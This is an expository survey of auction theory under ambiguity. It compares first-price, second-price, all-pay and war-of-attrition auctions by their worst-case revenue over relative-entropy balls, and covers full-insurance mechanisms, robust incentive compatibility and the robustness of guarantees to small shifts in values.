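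By the confidence rule with one degree of freedom, a radius of 0.02 suits a seller with records of about 96 past auctions. Such a seller gains 0.022 in guaranteed revenue, nearly 8%, by choosing a first-price auction over a second-price one. This choice doesn't change expected revenue under P, whereas a cautious posted price lowers it slightly. More doubt widens the gaps between formats. At a radius of 1, the guarantees are about 0.16 for the first-price auction, 0.09 for the all-pay auction, 0.07 for the second-price auction and 0.01 for the war of attrition. At moderate radii, though, finding another bidder is worth more than choosing the right format. A third bidder would raise the second-price auction's expected revenue under P to 0.5, and its guarantee at a radius of 0.02 to about 0.455.

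### Second-price against all-pay

The theorem doesn't rank the second-price and all-pay auctions. A bidder with value 0.60 always pays 0.18 in the all-pay auction. In the second-price auction, the same bidder pays less than 0.18 if the rival's value is below 0.18, more if it is between 0.18 and 0.60, and nothing if it is above 0.60. The payments therefore cross twice as the rival's value rises, so neither auction passes the single-crossing test against the other.

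For uniform values and a ball on joint distributions, the all-pay auction earns the most in the worst case at every radius. It has the same mean revenue under P as the second-price auction, and the distribution functions of the two revenues cross only once, at about 0.43. For any revenue level below that point, the second-price auction is more likely to earn less than that level. Its average revenue is also lower over any given share of the worst outcomes. Since the worst case puts more weight on low revenues than on high ones, the second-price auction has the lower guarantee.

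The order reverses if high values are common enough. With F(v) = v^1.5, both auctions earn 0.45 under P, but the variance is 0.055 for the second-price auction and 0.065 for the all-pay auction. At a radius of 0.02, the second-price auction guarantees about 0.4035 and the all-pay auction about 0.3997. The same check of the two revenue distributions shows that the second-price auction guarantees more at every radius. Within the family F(v) = v^a, the small-radius ranking switches when a is about 1.27.

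Baik and Hwang use the same two distributions to show, correctly, that no general ranking exists. But the caption of their graph appears to swap the two labels, putting the second-price auction ahead for uniform values and behind for F(v) = v^1.5.

### The same ranking with a penalty

A seller who penalises relative entropy, instead of capping it, ranks the formats in the same way. Let G(η) be an auction's guarantee at radius η. An opponent who pays λ per unit of relative entropy can first decide how much to use and then do as much damage as possible with that amount. The penalised value is therefore

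M(λ) = min over η ≥ 0 of { G(η) + λη }.

If one auction has the higher G at every radius, it also has the higher M at every λ. Strzalecki uses the same method in a proof about variational preferences, minimising first over distributions with equal penalty and then over the penalty. The converse also holds, because the duality formula recovers G(η) as the highest value of M(λ) − λη. Ranking the auctions by G at a single radius is not enough to rank them by M, since the opponent may use more or less relative entropy than that.

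The last column of the table above gives M at λ = 1, where the order is the same. Baik and Hwang state that their results extend to this rule and to an even broader class of uncertainty-averse preferences.

### Does doubt add anything to dislike of risk?

In the table, the formats with the lowest variance also have the highest guarantees, so a simpler explanation may be that the seller just wants steady revenue. Economists already knew that sellers who trust P but dislike risk tend to prefer first-price auctions. Waehrer, Harstad and Rothkopf (1998), in *Auction Form Preferences of Risk-Averse Bid Takers*, showed that every risk-averse seller prefers a first-price auction with a suitable reserve price (the lowest price the seller will accept) to any other "standard" auction. Hu, Matthews and Zou (2010), in *Risk Aversion and Optimal Reserve Prices in First and Second-Price Auctions*, explain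 that these sellers prefer it to the second-price auction because the winning price is less risky.

For a ball on joint distributions, the objection is correct, since the guarantee depends only on the distribution of revenue under P. A stronger statement also holds, because the rearrangement-invariant sets include those that cap every likelihood ratio at some c. The worst case over such a set is the average of the lowest 1/c share of revenues, as in conditional value-at-risk. Baik and Hwang's theorem applies for every c, so whatever lowest share is averaged, the first-price auction does at least as well as the second-price auction. This is the definition of second-order stochastic dominance, so every risk-averse seller who trusts P also prefers the first-price auction.

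The converse also holds. Any decreasing set of weights is a mixture of averages over lowest shares, so an auction that dominates another in this sense has at least as high a guarantee for every rearrangement-invariant set. *Probabilistic sophistication, second order stochastic dominance and uncertainty aversion* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2012) characterises the uncertainty-averse preferences that respect second-order stochastic dominance.

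The theorem still applies to auctions that earlier work did not cover. Baik and Hwang point out that the argument of Waehrer and colleagues relies on losers paying nothing, which excludes the all-pay auction and the war of attrition. Checking one crossing in a single bidder's payments is also easier than deriving the whole distribution of revenue.

Penalising relative entropy at λ amounts to having the utility function −exp(−revenue/λ), so results about risk-averse sellers also apply to a seller who is unsure. Hu and colleagues prove that a more risk-averse seller sets a lower reserve price in both the first-price and the second-price auction, because a lower reserve reduces the chance of no sale. They also prove that, with any risk aversion, the reserve is lower in the first-price auction than in the second-price auction.

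With two uniform bidders and an object that is worthless to the seller, a seller with no doubts sets a reserve of 0.5 in either format. In the second-price auction, the condition of Hu and colleagues for the best reserve r becomes

(1 − r)/λ = exp(r/λ) − 1.

At λ = 1 the solution is about 0.443, and the corresponding condition for the first-price auction gives about 0.429. So doubt makes the seller more willing to sell, as it did with the posted price.

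### When the seller is sure that values are independent

Risk aversion is not a full explanation when the seller rules out some joint distributions. For example, the seller may be sure that the two values are independent but unsure how each one is distributed. Rearranging an independent distribution usually makes it no longer independent, so the original argument doesn't apply.

Baik and Hwang show that the ranking still holds as long as the set contains every rearrangement that keeps the values independent. The main step is to show that the worst case still overweights low values. If the second bidder's distribution is held fixed, expected revenue rises with the first bidder's value, so moving the first bidder's largest likelihood ratios to the lowest values can only reduce it. Doing the same for the second bidder can only reduce it further, and the two values stay independent throughout.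 If the bidders start with the same distribution, they also end with the same one, so the result also covers sellers who are sure that the bidders share a distribution. As Baik and Hwang note, K. C. Lo had already shown in 1998 that the first-price auction beats the second-price auction for one set of this kind, in which both bidders share an unknown distribution whose likelihood ratio lies between fixed limits.

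With such a set, two auctions with the same distribution of revenue under P can have different guarantees, and comparing the spreads of their revenue can give the wrong answer. Let each bidder's distribution have relative entropy of at most 0.01 with respect to the uniform distribution, so that the relative entropy of the joint distribution is at most 0.02, as before.

| Format | Guarantee, any joint distribution within 0.02 | Guarantee, independent values, each within 0.01 |
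|---|---|---|
| First-price | 0.309 | 0.312 |
| Second-price | 0.2872 | 0.2925 |
| All-pay | 0.2919 | 0.2919 |
| War of attrition | 0.232 | 0.257 |

When the values are assumed independent, the second-price auction earns more in the worst case than the all-pay auction, although its revenue still varies more under P. One low value is enough to make revenue low in a second-price auction, and a second low value in the same auction reduces it little further. An opponent who may choose any joint distribution therefore pairs low values with high ones to reduce revenue in more auctions. Independence rules out this pairing. The assumption doesn't affect the all-pay auction, because revenue there is the sum of two separate bids and the opponent gains nothing by linking the values.

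The difference between the two auctions is only 0.0006, too small to be a reason for choosing either format. But no risk-averse seller who trusts P would prefer the second-price auction here, whatever their utility function. Knowing about independence can therefore lead a seller to make a choice that reveals doubt about P, as knowing the odds of urn A does in Ellsberg's experiment.

### The opposite ranking for affiliated values

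The best-known ranking of auction formats is the reverse of this one. It applies to affiliated values, which roughly means that a high value for one bidder makes high values for the others more likely. Bidders for an oil field or a painting might have affiliated values if they respond to the same news. Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, found that with such values and risk-neutral bidders, the second-price auction earns more on average than the first-price auction. Krishna and Morgan (1997), in *An Analysis of the War of Attrition and the All-Pay Auction*, extended the comparison to auctions where losers pay. They found that the war of attrition earns at least as much as the second-price and all-pay auctions, which both earn at least as much as the first-price auction. They assume affiliation is weak enough that bidders with higher values still bid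 more.

Their explanation is the linkage principle. Let e(z, v) be the expected payment of a bidder who has value v but bids as if it were z. As v rises, the bidder's equilibrium payment e(v, v) changes because the bid is higher and because the bidder expects stronger rivals. The first effect is the same in every format, because at the best bid the extra expected payment from bidding slightly more equals the value of the extra chance of winning, which doesn't depend on the format. The second effect does depend on the format. Stronger rivals raise the winner's price in a second-price auction and the chance of paying without winning when losers pay, so in both cases the expected payment rises faster with v. Since a bidder with the lowest value pays nothing on average in any of the formats, a payment that rises faster is higher at every other value.

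A payment that rises with the rival's value helps a seller who trusts an affiliated P, because it draws more from bidders with high values, but it hurts a seller who fears that values are lower than P suggests. Baik and Hwang prove that whenever one of the four formats beats another by the single-crossing test under independence, the linkage principle ranks the pair the other way under affiliation.

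In an example from Krishna and Morgan, two bidders' signals v and w lie between 0 and 1 and have joint density (4/5)(1 + vw). If each bidder's value equals their signal, expected revenue under P is 0.368 in the first-price auction, 0.373 in the second-price auction, 0.380 in the all-pay auction and 0.390 in the war of attrition. The ranking of the second-price and all-pay auctions is again not general, as Krishna and Morgan find that the second-price auction earns more when the object is worth the fourth power of the signal.

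When there is both doubt about the prior and affiliation between values, the better auction depends on which is stronger. Baik and Hwang compare the first-price and second-price auctions for values distributed uniformly on a band around equality, varying the width of the band and the radius of the set of priors. A narrow band, which means strong affiliation, favours the second-price auction, and a large radius, which means more doubt, favours the first-price auction.

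In the example with density (4/5)(1 + vw), the second-price auction earns only 0.006 more than the first-price auction under P, but the standard deviation of its revenue is 0.246, against 0.128 for the first-price auction. Under the small-radius rule, the first-price auction has the higher guarantee once the radius exceeds about 0.0012. The confidence rule gives that radius to a seller with records of about 1,600 auctions, so a seller with fewer records would choose the first-price auction here despite the affiliation.

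Baik and Hwang also consider a seller who is drawn to ambiguity and judges each auction by its best case over the set. This seller overweights high values, so the ranking under independence is the reverse of the worst-case seller's and agrees with the linkage principle. Ambiguity and affiliation then affect the ranking in the same direction, so it also holds when values are affiliated.

### An auction with no uncertainty about revenue

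The first-price auction is the best of these four formats, but other mechanisms can do better. Baik and Hwang cite a 2006 result by Bose and coauthors that when only the seller is averse to ambiguity, an optimal auction yields the same revenue whatever the bidders' values are.

With uniform values, one way to do this is to give the object to the bidder with the higher value and charge a bidder with value v, whose rival has value w,

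v²/2 − w²/2 + 1/6.

The average of w²/2 under P is 1/6, so a bidder who trusts P expects to pay v²/2, as in the other formats, and has the same reasons to take part and report honestly. The two payments always add up to 1/3, so the seller is guaranteed 1/3 at every radius. No auction that always sells to the bidder with the higher value, and charges a bidder with value zero nothing on average, can guarantee more, because every such auction earns an average of 1/3 under P, which is in the seller's set. If the seller may keep the object, the same method with a reserve price of 0.5 guarantees 5/12, the highest average revenue that any auction can earn under P.

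Few sellers could get bidders to accept such rules. A bidder with value 0.1 who loses to a rival with value 0.15 has to pay 0.16, while a bidder with value 0.6 who loses to one with value 0.9 receives 0.06. The payments also depend on P, and Baik and Hwang think such auctions are rare because they depend on bidders' beliefs, which they also see as a reason to compare familiar formats. Revenue stays constant only if the bidders trust P too. A bidder with a value near zero who suspects that the rival's value is lower than P suggests would expect to pay something for almost no chance of a worthwhile win, and would stay away.

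## Which auction is best when the bidders are unsure?

In the reverse case, an experienced seller trusts P, and each bidder judges a bid by its worst expected payoff over a neighbourhood of P. The bidders' doubts change what they bid, so auction formats that raise equal revenue from bidders who trust P may raise different amounts from these bidders. The seller can also design payments that exploit the difference in beliefs.

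In the running example of two bidders with uniform values, each bidder now considers every distribution of the rival's value within a relative entropy of 0.0201 of P. Let q(v) be the lowest chance, over this ball, that the rival's value is below v. The coin calculation again gives q(0.5) = 0.40. If the object goes to the higher value, a bidder with value 0.6 wins with probability 0.6 under P and with probability q(0.6), about 0.501, in the worst case.

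### Paying the losers

In *Optimal auctions with ambiguity*, Bose, Ozdenoren and Pape (2006) found that such a seller can always do best with a full-insurance auction. In this auction, a bidder's payoff depends on their own value but not on the rival's. The seller therefore has to pay the losers to make up for not getting the object.

The proof turns any other mechanism into a full-insurance one. Suppose a bidder who reports v receives a payoff that varies with the rival's value, and let K be its lowest expected value over the ball. The seller instead gives the bidder K for certain and keeps the difference between the old payoff and K. An honest bidder is equally well off, because the old payoff was also worth K to them. By the definition of K, the difference has an expected value of at least zero under every distribution in the ball. P is one of these, so the seller expects to gain or break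 even. Bidders with other values have no new reason to report v, because the difference is an extra charge on anyone who does.

In effect, the seller and the bidder make a side bet. The bidder fears strong rivals more than the seller thinks justified, so the seller can profitably insure the bidder against meeting one. With a relative-entropy ball, the seller strictly gains from this insurance whenever the bidder's payoff varies, because tilting the distribution then lowers the payoff's mean. The result also holds for a seller who has doubts, provided every distribution in the seller's set is also in the bidders' set.

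The seller still has to leave bidders enough to make honesty worthwhile. A bidder with value v who reports a slightly lower value z gets at least the payoff of z plus (v − z)q(z). The guaranteed payoff must therefore rise with v at a rate of at least q(v), which makes the lowest possible payoff

U(v) = ∫₀^v q(z) dz.

Under full insurance, an unsure bidder with value v = 0.6 pays 0.467 after winning and receives 0.133 after losing, so their payoff is 0.133 either way. A bidder with the same value who trusts P has an expected payoff of 0.18. The seller expects to collect 0.227 from the unsure bidder, compared with 0.18 from the one who trusts P.

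Bose and colleagues work out the best auction for a contamination set, including the reserve price. The highest bidder above the reserve wins and pays their own bid, and everyone who bids above the reserve receives a gift that grows with the bid. The gift makes it optimal to bid one's true value. If values are uniform and the contamination has weight 0.2, the reserve falls from 0.5 to 0.444, a bid of 0.6 earns a gift of 0.065, and expected revenue rises from 0.417 to 0.453. More ambiguity thus raises revenue and makes the object less likely to go unsold. At a weight of 1, the gift disappears and the seller takes the whole surplus.

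Risk aversion would not have the same effect. Bose and colleagues compare their result with work by Maskin and Riley (1984) on bidders who trust P but dislike risk. When those bidders care only about their net gain, a full-insurance auction earns the seller the same as a second-price auction and less than a first-price auction. The seller can benefit from leaving some risk with a risk-averse bidder, because this makes imitating that bidder less attractive.

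Full-insurance auctions are nevertheless rare, which Bose and colleagues call a puzzle. They suggest that maxmin preferences may describe bidders poorly, or that ambiguity may matter little in real markets. The closest practical example is the Amsterdam auction, in which the price rises until two bidders remain, who then submit final bids. The loser receives 10–30% of the difference between their bid and the price at which the first stage ended. This is usually too little for full insurance.

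The seller also needs to know how unsure the bidders are. Suppose the seller designs the payments for a radius of 0.0201, but a bidder with value 0.6 trusts P. If the rival is honest, this bidder does best by reporting 0.5, which gives an expected payoff of 0.138, compared with 0.133 for reporting 0.6.

### Why averaging helps a doubtful bidder

Baik and Hwang (2021), in *Auction design with ambiguity*, ask when a familiar format is best instead. Their seller trusts P, and each bidder's set is a ball around P defined by some divergence. The divergence must be zero when Q equals P and infinite when Q allows an event that P rules out. It must also change continuously as one mixes P with a distribution whose likelihood ratio is bounded. The remaining requirements concern what happens when someone sorts the outcomes into groups and observes only the group:

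- **Less information.** Grouping never raises the divergence of Q from P. This is known as the data-processing property.
- **No loss of evidence.** Grouping leaves the divergence unchanged if all outcomes in the same group have the same likelihood ratio.

Relative entropy meets all these conditions. So do other divergences built from convex functions of the likelihood ratio, and so does the divergence that generates the contamination set.

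Grouping matters here because a bidder either wins or loses. Let π(w) be a bidder's payoff when the rival's value is w. Replace it with π̄, which pays the average of π under P over all the rivals this bidder beats, and the corresponding average over all the rivals who win. For any Q in the ball, construct another distribution Q̄ that keeps Q's chance of winning but spreads probability within each of the two events in the same proportions as P. By the second property, D(Q̄‖P) equals the divergence between the two chances of winning. By the first, this is at most D(Q‖P), so Q̄ is also in the ball. Since π̄ is constant within each event,

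E_Q[π̄] = E_Q̄[π] ≥ the lowest expected value of π over the ball.

This is true for every Q, so averaging never lowers the worst-case payoff. The bidder now has to worry only about how often they will win, not about which rivals they will beat.

A second-price auction shows how much this is worth. A bidder with value 0.6 gains 0.6 − w when the rival's value w is lower, and nothing otherwise. The bidder's worst-case expected gain over the ball is 0.141. A fixed price of 0.30 for winning would cost the bidder the same on average under P, but would raise the worst-case expected gain to 0.150. The seller could take some of that improvement as revenue.

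Averaging can undermine truthful reporting, because the new payoff may tempt bidders with other values to report v. Baik and Hwang therefore add a second step, which lowers the payoffs for winning and losing by the same amount until the worst-case payoff equals U(v). They prove that truthful reporting is then optimal if winning is at least as good as losing and q(v) never falls as v rises. Both conditions hold in the example. The seller therefore need only consider payments that depend on a bidder's own report and on whether they win, but not otherwise on the rival's value. First-price, all-pay and full-insurance auctions have this form, while the second-price auction and the war of attrition do not.

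### One payoff for winning and one for losing

The seller now has only two numbers to choose for each value v, the payoff W after winning and the payoff L after losing. In the example, the problem is to minimise what the bidder expects to receive under P,

vW + (1 − v)L,

subject to q(v)W + (1 − q(v))L = U(v) and W ≥ L.

For the bidder with value 0.6, the seller gives W a weight of 0.6 and L a weight of 0.4, while in the bidder's worst case each has a weight of about half. If the seller raises L by 0.10, the bidder will accept a cut of almost 0.10 in W. Under P, the higher L costs the seller 0.04 on average and the lower W saves about 0.06. The seller therefore raises L and lowers W until they are equal, which fully insures the bidder, or until a rule about payments prevents further changes.

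Baik and Hwang solve the problem under several such rules. Their solutions are for efficient mechanisms, which always give the object to the bidder with the higher value. The table applies their formulas to the bidder with value 0.6.

| Rule about payments | Best mechanism | Payment after winning | Payment after losing | Expected payment under P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Full insurance | 0.467 | −0.133 | 0.227 |
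| Losers receive at most 0.05 | Hybrid | 0.385 | −0.050 | 0.211 |
| Losers receive nothing | First-price | 0.335 | 0 | 0.201 |
| Winners pay no more than losers | All-pay | 0.168 | 0.168 | 0.168 |

In the hybrid, the seller fully insures bidders with values below about 0.39, who need a payment of less than 0.05. Bidders with higher values receive the maximum of 0.05 if they lose, and are still better off winning. Their payments are the same as in a first-price auction with a reserve price of 0.39, followed by a premium of 0.05 to both the winner and the loser. Fully insuring every bidder would require premiums of up to 0.42.

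The third row supports the first-price auction. The second-price auction, one of its competitors, collects an expected 0.18 from this bidder, because bidding one's true value there is optimal whatever one believes. Averaged over all values, expected revenue is 0.409 with full insurance, 0.374 with the first-price auction, 0.333 with the second-price auction and 0.329 with the all-pay auction.

The rule in the last row suits contests, where losers cannot recover what they have spent. It allows any reimbursement of the winner, including full reimbursement, as in a "sad loser" auction, where the loser pays their bid and the winner pays nothing. That format would collect only 0.134 from the bidder with value 0.6. Charging the winner less than the loser widens the gap between winning and losing, and a bidder who fears losing values that discount at less than it costs the seller. Even the all-pay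 auction earns less here than it would from bidders who trust P.

### How doubt changes the first-price bid

In a first-price auction, a bidder with value v who bids as if it were z gets a worst-case payoff of (v − b(z))q(z), where b is the equilibrium bid. Bidding b(v) is optimal when

b(v) = v − U(v)/q(v).

The bidder with value 0.6 bids 0.6 − 0.1325/0.5007, or about 0.335, compared with 0.30 for someone who trusts P. Doubt raises the bid because shading reduces the worst-case chance of winning by a larger proportion than the chance under P. If this bidder copied the lower bid of someone with value 0.5, their chance of winning under P would drop from 0.6 to 0.5, a loss of 17%, while their worst-case chance would drop from 0.501 to 0.400, a loss of 20%.

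Pessimism alone does not have this effect. With a contamination set of weight 0.2, every worst-case chance of winning is 80% of the chance under P. Switching to a lower bid therefore reduces the chance of winning by the same proportion as before, so the bid stays at 0.30 and the first-price auction earns the same as the second-price auction. This weakens another of Baik and Hwang's results. They find that when the seller chooses who gets the object as well as the payments, and losers receive nothing, a first-price auction with a suitable reserve price is best. But they prove this only for contamination sets, for which a second-price auction with the same reserve does equally well.

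*Ambiguous beliefs and mechanism design* (Bodoh-Creed, 2012) characterises the best auction for arbitrary forms of ambiguous beliefs and shows that the ranking of first-price and second-price auctions depends on the form of ambiguity aversion. A set of priors that is not a divergence ball can reverse the ranking. For example, bidders might consider P, an alternative Q and every mixture of the two. Under Q, the rival's value has density 1 − 0.6v, and the remaining 30% of rivals have values very close to 1. A bidder with value 0.6 cannot expect to beat those rivals, and the others are weaker than under P, so this bidder lowers the bid to 0.278. The first-price auction then earns about 0.300, less than the second-price auction's 0.333. The case for the first-price auction therefore depends on the bidders' set of priors being roughly a divergence ball.

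The best auction also depends on how strongly bidders react to their uncertainty. Ma and Riedel (2026), in *First-price Sealed-bid Auctions with Smoothly Ambiguity-Averse Bidders*, study bidders who weigh several possible distributions rather than only the worst one. As bidders become more averse to ambiguity, their first-price bids rise towards the maxmin bids. When the seller compares average revenue in advance, the second-price auction earns more if bidders are neutral towards ambiguity, and the first-price auction earns more if they are averse enough.

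In a laboratory experiment, Chen, Katuščák and Ozdenoren (2007), in *Sealed bid auctions with ambiguity*, found that participants in first-price auctions bid less when they did not know the distribution of values. A relative-entropy ball predicts higher bids, and a contamination set predicts no change. The first-price auction still earned more than the second-price auction, but it did so whether or not participants knew the distribution, so ambiguity cannot be the whole reason.

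A similar ranking holds when several identical objects are sold to bidders who each want one. According to *Revenue effects of ambiguity in multi-unit auctions* (2025), if bidders have maxmin preferences and a suitably rich set of priors, the seller earns the most when winners pay their own bids and the least when every winner pays the highest losing bid.

In all these formats, bidders submit a single sealed bid or, in the multi-unit case, bid in a sequence of simple rounds. A seller who can run a more elaborate auction over time may do much better. Baik and Hwang cite a 2009 result by Bose and Daripa that a modified Dutch auction, in which the price falls until someone accepts it, can extract almost all the surplus from bidders with contamination sets. As with the two coin tosses, bidders may abandon their original plans as the price falls, and the seller can design the auction with this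 in mind.

### When honesty must be best under every belief

Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2021), in *Uncertainty in Mechanism Design*, reach a very different conclusion from similar sets of beliefs. In their model, which follows work by Truman Bewley, preferences can be incomplete. A bidder prefers one option to another only if it has at least as high an expected payoff under every distribution in the set, and otherwise leaves the two unranked. Their mechanisms have to make honesty preferable in this sense. With u(r, w) for the payoff from reporting r when the rival's value is w, the two approaches require

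- **Maxmin:** min over Q of E_Q[u(v, w)] ≥ min over Q of E_Q[u(r, w)];
- **Robust incentive compatibility:** E_Q[u(v, w)] ≥ E_Q[u(r, w)] for every Q in the set.

The maxmin condition compares the worst case from honesty with the worst case from lying, which may come from different distributions. Robust incentive compatibility compares honesty and lying under each distribution in the set. Any mechanism that satisfies robust incentive compatibility also satisfies the maxmin condition, but the converse does not always hold.

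The first-price auction fails the second test. Suppose bidders use the bids that are optimal under P, so someone with value 0.6 bids 0.30. Now let Q move two percentage points of probability from rivals with values between 0.5 and 0.6 to rivals with values below 0.5. The relative entropy of Q from P is only 0.0025. Under Q, a bid of 0.30 has an expected payoff of 0.180, while a bid of 0.25 wins 52% of the time and has an expected payoff of 0.182. Changing the bids does not solve the problem, because the best bid for someone with value v depends on how common rivals with values just below v are, relative to all weaker rivals, and this ratio varies within any ball around P, however small.

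Lopomo and colleagues prove a general result for sets that are rich enough. A set has full dimension if the only function of w with an expected value of zero under every member is zero itself. They also require that bidders with nearby values share a set of beliefs of full dimension. For each shared belief, the usual argument for revenue equivalence shows how a bidder's expected payoff must change with v. Since the resulting equation holds for every belief in a set of full dimension, it must hold separately for each w:

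u(v, w) − u(z, w) = ∫_z^v x(s, w) ds,

where x(s, w) is the chance that a bidder with value s wins against a rival with value w. If a higher report never lowers the chance of winning, honesty must then be optimal whatever the rival's value turns out to be. Such a mechanism is called ex post incentive compatible.

Suppose the object goes to the bidder with the higher value and a bidder with value zero pays nothing. Then only the second-price auction is feasible if the set of priors has full dimension, however small the set is. If the bidders have no doubt about the prior, the first-price and all-pay auctions are feasible too.

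A relative-entropy ball around a distribution on finitely many outcomes, each with positive probability, has full dimension at every positive radius. The same is true around a continuous P, except on events with probability zero under P, which also have probability zero under every distribution in the ball. Baik and Hwang's first-price result and the second-price result therefore apply to the same ball. The two results differ in how bidders compare honesty with lying.

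With incomplete preferences, one could also impose a weaker requirement, that no lie does better than honesty under every distribution in the set. The usual first-price bids would pass that test, because honesty is already optimal under P. Lopomo and colleagues instead require that bidders prefer honesty under every distribution, which rules out mechanisms in which bidders cannot rank the alternatives.

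A seller may still want unanimity, because the seller then doesn't need to know how bidders deal with doubt. Lopomo and colleagues note that the set of beliefs is compatible with maxmin, variational and several other kinds of preference. Koçyiğit, Iyengar and colleagues, in *Distributionally Robust Mechanism Design*, give the same reason for a seller who judges revenue by its worst case. They find that the second-price auction is optimal if the set contains every distribution of values within known limits. They also cite earlier work in which it is not optimal when the set contains only two distributions, usually far too few for the set to have full dimension. Zhou (2025) derives the robust requirement from the designer's doubts, showing that robustly incentive-compatible mechanisms are optimal when the designer is unsure what participants believe about each other.

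In the running example, the second-price auction earns the seller 11% less than the first-price auction and 19% less than full insurance. The 19% figure is less dependable, because the seller must know the radius to set the full-insurance payments but not to run a first-price auction. If both bidders have maxmin preferences over the same ball, the first-price auction earns at least as much as the second-price auction at every radius, and the same amount if they trust P. But each bidder in a first-price auction has to predict the other's bids, and so needs to know how unsure the other is, while bidders in a second-price auction don't have to predict anything.

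## Does the guarantee hold just outside the neighbourhood?

A payoff guarantee covers only the distributions in the set. The radius is a matter of judgement, so the true distribution may easily lie a little outside. If its relative entropy is just slightly too high, the seller loses little. With values uniform between 0 and 1 and a price of 0.5, a 10% increase in the radius from 0.0201 lowers the guarantee from 0.200 to about 0.1975. But the true distribution can also lie outside because some buyers' values are a cent lower than P allows, in which case its relative entropy may be infinite. A posted price is the simplest case for testing whether this matters.

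### The price and its guarantee

At a price p, revenue is p if the buyer accepts and zero otherwise, so the seller only needs to know the chance of a sale. Under P this chance is 1 − p. Let s be the chance under Q. Grouping outcomes never raises relative entropy, as *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) proves, so any Q in the ball must satisfy

s log(s/(1 − p)) + (1 − s) log((1 − s)/p) ≤ η.

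Conversely, the opponent can reach any s that meets this limit by multiplying the density of P by s/(1 − p) above the price and by (1 − s)/p below it. The resulting Q has exactly the relative entropy on the left-hand side. The ball therefore reduces to a range of sale probabilities, and the guarantee is p times the lowest of them. At a radius of 0.0201, this gives the guarantees found earlier, 0.200 for a price of 0.5 and about 0.202 for a price of 0.45.

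| Radius | Best price | Its guarantee | Guarantee if the price stays at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.005 | 0.475 | 0.226 | 0.225 |
| 0.0201 | 0.448 | 0.202 | 0.200 |
| 0.1 | 0.381 | 0.151 | 0.140 |
| 0.5 | 0.231 | 0.069 | 0.024 |
| 1 | 0.136 | 0.033 | 0 |

For small radii, the small-radius rule gives a best price of about 0.5 − √(2η)/4 and a guarantee of about 0.25 − √(2η)/4 + η/8. Both fall by almost the same amount, but the guarantee starts at half the price, so its percentage fall is about twice as large. At a radius of 0.0201, the price drops by 10% and the guarantee by 19%. The term η/8 is the gain from changing the price. At that radius, it recovers about 0.0025 of the 0.05 loss in the guarantee. A seller with mild doubts should expect less revenue but has little need to change the price. At a radius of 0.5, the choice of price matters a great deal, because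 the best price guarantees almost three times as much revenue as a price of 0.5.

A seller who can draw the price at random does slightly better still. The worst case for a price of 0.448 makes low values more common, and under that Q the seller would earn a little more at either 0.41 or 0.50. This suggests mixing several prices. The best mixture has a density proportional to 1/p² between 2R and 0.5, where R is its guarantee and solves

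4R − 1 − log(4R) = η.

At a radius of 0.0201, R is 0.2031 and the prices run from 0.406 to 0.5. Under the worst-case distribution for this mixture, every price in that range earns R and every other price earns less. No selling mechanism can earn more than the best posted price when the distribution is known, so no mechanism can guarantee more than R.

### When a value slips by a cent

In *Robust Robustness*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2024) ask whether a guarantee nearly holds at distributions close to the set. They measure closeness with the weak topology, in which a sequence of distributions converges if the expected value of every bounded, continuous function converges. Lowering every value by a cent is then a small change, and so is moving a tiny amount of probability anywhere. They call a guarantee robust if, along every sequence that converges to a member of the set or to a limit of members,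 any shortfall of the expected payoff below the guarantee shrinks to zero.

Their opening example is a seller who knows only the buyer's median value. If the median is $10, at least half of buyers accept a price of $10, which guarantees $5 on average, and no other mechanism guarantees as much. But if the median is $9.99, every buyer's value may be $9.99, in which case the seller earns nothing at that price.

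Relative entropy does not measure this kind of closeness. If P puts probability one on a value of $10, then a Q that puts probability one on $9.99 is at infinite relative entropy from P, and so is a Q that puts probability one on $1. Ball and Kattwinkel make the same point about every divergence that is infinite when an event has positive probability under Q but zero probability under P.

They call a set globally robust if every bounded payoff has a robust guarantee over it. The October 2024 version of their paper proves that relative-entropy balls are not globally robust, as long as every state has others arbitrarily close to it. For example, suppose an artificial contract pays 0 if the buyer's value is a ratio of two whole numbers and 1 otherwise. If P is uniform, such ratios have probability zero under every Q in the ball, so the contract guarantees 1. But it pays 0 under a distribution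 spread evenly over 0.0001, 0.0002 and so on up to 1, which is very close to uniform in the weak topology.

Nobody sells objects on such terms, and the theorem leaves open whether an ordinary price has the same weakness. The answer depends on P.

### If P is a list of values

Suppose P gives equal probability to the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The best price under P is 0.6, which earns 0.36. It is also the best posted price in the ball with radius 0.0201, where it guarantees 0.300. In the worst case half of all buyers accept, and a third of those have a value of exactly 0.6. If their values are slightly below 0.6 instead, they refuse. If values can shift this way, the price guarantees only 0.182.

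The seller can avoid the loss by charging 0.599, which keeps the guarantee at 0.300 to three decimal places. No distribution in the ball puts any probability on a value of 0.599, so a small enough slip has no effect. However, the definition only concerns slips that shrink towards zero, so a price of 0.599 satisfies it even though a slip of 0.002 causes the same loss as before. To be safe against slips of up to 0.03, the seller has to charge 0.57, which lowers the guarantee to 0.285.

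*Knowledge-Based Mechanisms* (Zhang and Zhou, 2026) describes a similar remedy by Madarász and Prat (2017) for a seller whose model of buyers' preferences is slightly wrong. The seller finds the best prices under the model and then discounts them. This is nearly optimal when the model's errors are small.

A July 2025 version of Ball and Kattwinkel's paper shows that the failure at 0.6 is typical. Suppose a mechanism is the best one for a distribution, and that distribution is the worst one in the set for the mechanism, so that the two form a saddle point. If the distribution has finitely many possible values and the seller's payoff is positive, the guarantee is not robust. The seller charges some type of buyer exactly what that buyer is willing to pay, so a buyer willing to pay slightly less walks away.

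A relative-entropy ball around a list of past values contains only distributions on that list, and the standard minimax theorem gives a saddle point. The exact best mechanism for such a ball therefore always fails the test, even if the seller can use random prices. Mechanisms that are almost as good can pass it, as the price 0.599 does.

### If P is continuous

When P has a density, each individual value has probability zero under P, and therefore under every Q in the ball. This appears to remove the problem.

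Ball and Kattwinkel show that a guarantee over a closed set is robust exactly when lowering the payoff at each jump to its lowest nearby level leaves the guarantee unchanged. For a posted price, this lowering means assuming that a buyer whose value equals the price refuses to buy. Such buyers have probability zero under every Q in the ball, so the guarantee does not change, and it is therefore robust if the ball is closed.

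A closed set contains the limit of every weakly convergent sequence of its members. The bound on relative entropy prevents the opponent from concentrating any fixed share of the probability in ever narrower bands around the price, so the limit cannot put a lump of probability exactly at the price. With uniform P and a radius of 0.0201, a band that holds 10% of the probability must be at least 0.05 wide, and one that holds 1% must be at least 0.0005 wide.

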